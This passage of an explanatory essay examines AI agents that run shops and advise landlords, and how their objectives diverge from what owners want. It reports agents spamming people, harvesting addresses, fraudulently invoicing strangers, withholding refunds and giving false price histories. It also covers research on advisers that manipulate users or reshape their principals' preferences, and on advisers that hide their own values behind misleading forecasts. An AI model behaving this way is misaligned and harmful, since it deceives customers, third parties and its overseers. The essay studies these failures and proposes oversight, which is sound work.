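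The models often identified their setting as a simulation, and some reasoned that no real customer would suffer, so they might behave better in a real shop. Some owners might also be happy with a manager who bluffed suppliers, as human negotiators often do. But an owner could be liable for a price agreement even if they didn't want it.

#### What "make money" leaves out

An instruction to maximize the bank balance after a year gives an AI agent no reason to consider what happens later. Suppose a customer whose purchases usually bring in 50 cents of profit a week wants $3.50 back for a spoiled sandwich. If refusing would lose the customer for good, the refund is worth paying only if more than seven weeks remain. An agent judged on its balance at the end of December should therefore pay the refund in June and refuse it in December, while an owner who plans to keep the business should pay both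 times.

The owner probably also wants to pay what they owe, even to a customer who will never return. The instruction omits this because a human manager wouldn't normally need to be told. The simulation's instructions go further than most owners would by stating that only the balance will count. A model that withholds refunds may be interpreting those instructions correctly, in which case better instructions would help. It would be a worse problem if the model also withheld refunds for an owner who had just asked it to "run the shop well."

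#### Trials with real money

The company Bottleneck Labs gave seven AI models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible. It reports in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) that after 72 hours the agents had sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and emailed them repeatedly. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it began billing strangers for work it had never done, for a total of more than $12,000. Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices. The agents were dealing with real people, so their behavior can't be excused on the grounds that nobody would suffer.

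Andon Labs wrote down more of what it wanted when it let three newer models start 15 real businesses in November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, the rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within a day. Every business lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the results, which add up as follows:

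| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra won without selling anything, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Profit over 77 hours is a poor measure of a business's health, because a new firm usually has to spend money before it has customers.

Andon Labs has also given an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, and the goal of turning a profit. The length of the lease gives Luna a reason to keep customers' goodwill over time. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules. By September 2026 the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*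 (2026).

### When an adviser can change the preferences that judge it

The owners in these trials presumably wanted the same things at the end as at the beginning. But a landlord might use an AI adviser for years and come to want different things because of its advice. It would then be unclear whether to judge the advice by the landlord's old preferences or the new ones.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI agent whose actions can change a person's reward function. In the usual mathematical model, each action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the results. Carroll and colleagues instead make the person's reward function part of the state.

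Suppose the owner of the hypothetical 100-apartment building minds each empty apartment as much as losing another $1,500 a month. Having 97 tenants at $1,500 is then worth $145,500 − 3 × $1,500 = $141,000 a month to the owner, and having 95 tenants at $1,560 is worth $148,200 − 5 × $1,500 = $140,700. The owner slightly prefers the lower rent.

Now suppose that an adviser can spend the first year sending reports about the income lost to low rents, and that by the second year these would make the owner stop minding vacancies. The adviser has three plans:

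- Keep: charge $1,500 in both years and send no such reports.
- Wait: send the reports, charge $1,500 in the first year and $1,560 in the second.
- Push: send the reports and charge $1,560 in both years.

The table adds up one month from each year. "Initial" scores both months by the owner's original preferences, "final" scores both by those the owner ends up with, and "current" scores each month by the owner's preferences at the time.

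| Plan | Initial | Final | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | **$282,000** | $282,000 | $282,000 |
| Wait | $281,700 | $293,700 | **$289,200** |
| Push | $281,400 | **$296,400** | $288,900 |

Each standard leads to a different plan. Judging by the owner's final preferences lets the adviser justify the first year's vacancies by later persuading the owner not to mind them. Judging by current preferences respects the owner's wishes in the first year, but still rewards the adviser for changing them.

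Holding the adviser to the owner's initial preferences prevents this, but it would also stop the owner from learning. March argued that people sometimes discover what they want by trying things. An owner might read an honest report and decide, after some thought, that the old dislike of vacancies was only a habit. The adviser would still act on that dislike.

The results also depend on an arbitrary choice between subtracting $1,500 for each vacancy and adding $1,500 for each filled home. The owner would make the same decisions either way, because the second method only adds $150,000 to the value of every month in which they care about vacancies. But Keep would then score $582,000 by all three standards and easily beat the other plans, because an owner who stopped caring would lose that extra value. An adviser that maximized current preferences would try to make the owner care less under the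 first method and as much as possible under the second. The owner's choices about rent don't show which method is right.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned agent should do, including these three. Another definition uses the preferences the person would have developed without the AI system, though these are very hard to know. A more cautious one allows only plans that are better than doing nothing according to every version of the person's preferences. In the example, this rules out Wait and Push, but it could also rule out a useful report just because the person disliked the idea beforehand. They conclude that every definition either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious, and there may be no simple solution.

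Later work suggests that ordinary training could produce this kind of influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on positive feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when only 2% of users were susceptible, and behaved normally with the rest. A company that tested its AI adviser only on a few skeptical executives could therefore miss its manipulation of others.

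### What developers ask their models to do

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should behave. Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a person is asking for, what they ultimately want to achieve, and which unstated standards an answer should meet. Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and volunteer information the person would probably want. It can voice concerns, but it should respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make, and it shouldn't influence them in ways that bypass their reasoning.

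OpenAI's Model Spec gives similar guidance. If a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the model should briefly say so and then respect the user's decision. It shouldn't keep raising the objection or steer the user toward its own agenda. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgment about what is good, while OpenAI places more emphasis on a chain of command that determines whose instructions take priority.

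Suppose the owner of the 100-apartment building asks an assistant for the most profitable rent. The literal answer is $1,560. By either company's standards, a good answer would add that two more apartments would be empty and that the estimate leaves out the cost of finding new tenants. The assistant might also ask whether the owner has a minimum occupancy in mind. If the owner says that only income matters, it should recommend $1,560 without bringing up occupancy every month.

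An assistant that sets the rents itself faces a harder problem. It might leave another home empty to earn as little as $36 more a month. Few owners want to discuss every trade that small, but many would want to know that the assistant was making them. It could ask once how much income the owner would give up to keep one more apartment occupied, and use the answer from then on. But the owner may answer "Would you pay $1,350 a month to avoid a vacancy?" differently from "Would you leave a home empty for $1,350 a month?"

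These documents describe what developers want, but models don't always comply. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing their interests. Eight months after Anthropic published that guidance, Opus 5.5 gave its simulated suppliers false price histories.

### Advisers with values of their own

An adviser can also serve a goal that its principal doesn't have. If the assistant secretly valued each filled home at $1,400 a month, it would recommend a rent of $1,500, and an owner who cared only about income would lose $2,700 a month. The owner might never find out, because the assistant could give a pessimistic forecast as its reason. Claudius's discounts had a similar effect, though Claudius didn't hide them.

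Some people would prefer an assistant like this because the rent also affects tenants, whose interests matter too. But if millions of landlords used the same assistant, its developer would be setting housing policy without any public decision. The assistant could also give low-income tenants' interests too little weight as easily as too much. If an assistant openly says that a rent increase might force some families to move, the owner can weigh that, and others can see what the assistant is doing. Refusing to fix prices is different, because owners have no right to an adviser that will break the law for them.

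Giving too many moral reminders would also be a mistake. An owner who has already thought about vacancies learns nothing from repeated warnings about them, and may switch to an assistant that gives none.

### Protecting the owner's goals

Written constraints are the easiest safeguard to add. An explicit ban worked best in Köbis and colleagues' experiments, and a vending machine's owner could add one sentence requiring honest dealings and prompt refunds. Procedures can help too. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes to Claudius was making it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

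But constraints protect only what someone thought to include. Seymour Cash's limits on discounts led to more refunds, and no shop owner would have thought to write a rule about onions. Constraints can also weaken over time, as the government alleges happened with the limits on RealPage's automatic rent changes. Recording who can relax each constraint, and requiring a reason when they do, would help.

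An owner also needs information about outcomes that the agent's objective leaves out. A monthly report on a vending machine could list refunds requested and paid next to profit, and a landlord's report could show how much extra income was earned for each additional vacancy. The figures should come from bank and customer records where possible, because an agent that misleads a customer about a refund might also mislead its owner. The agent may be more candid in its private notes, as Opus 4.6 was, but developers can't count on that once models learn that people read those notes.

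Reports change little if everyone who reads them wants a higher score. Seymour Cash had a revenue target and ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. A company should therefore have its goals reviewed by people whose pay doesn't depend on the tool's measure of success and who don't use the same AI adviser to prepare for the review. A landlord might include a building manager and someone who handles tenants' complaints. The reviewers would need enough authority to change the objective, because managers could otherwise ignore them.

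Before adopting the adviser, the company could write down what it wants, why, and how much income it would give up for it. Once a year, reviewers could compare this statement with the company's current choices and ask what evidence or argument led to any changes. They shouldn't treat the statement as binding, since the company may have learned something since writing it. But if the landlord used to accept $1,350 less a month to keep one more home occupied and now won't accept $36 less, the adviser's recommendation alone is a weak reason for the change.
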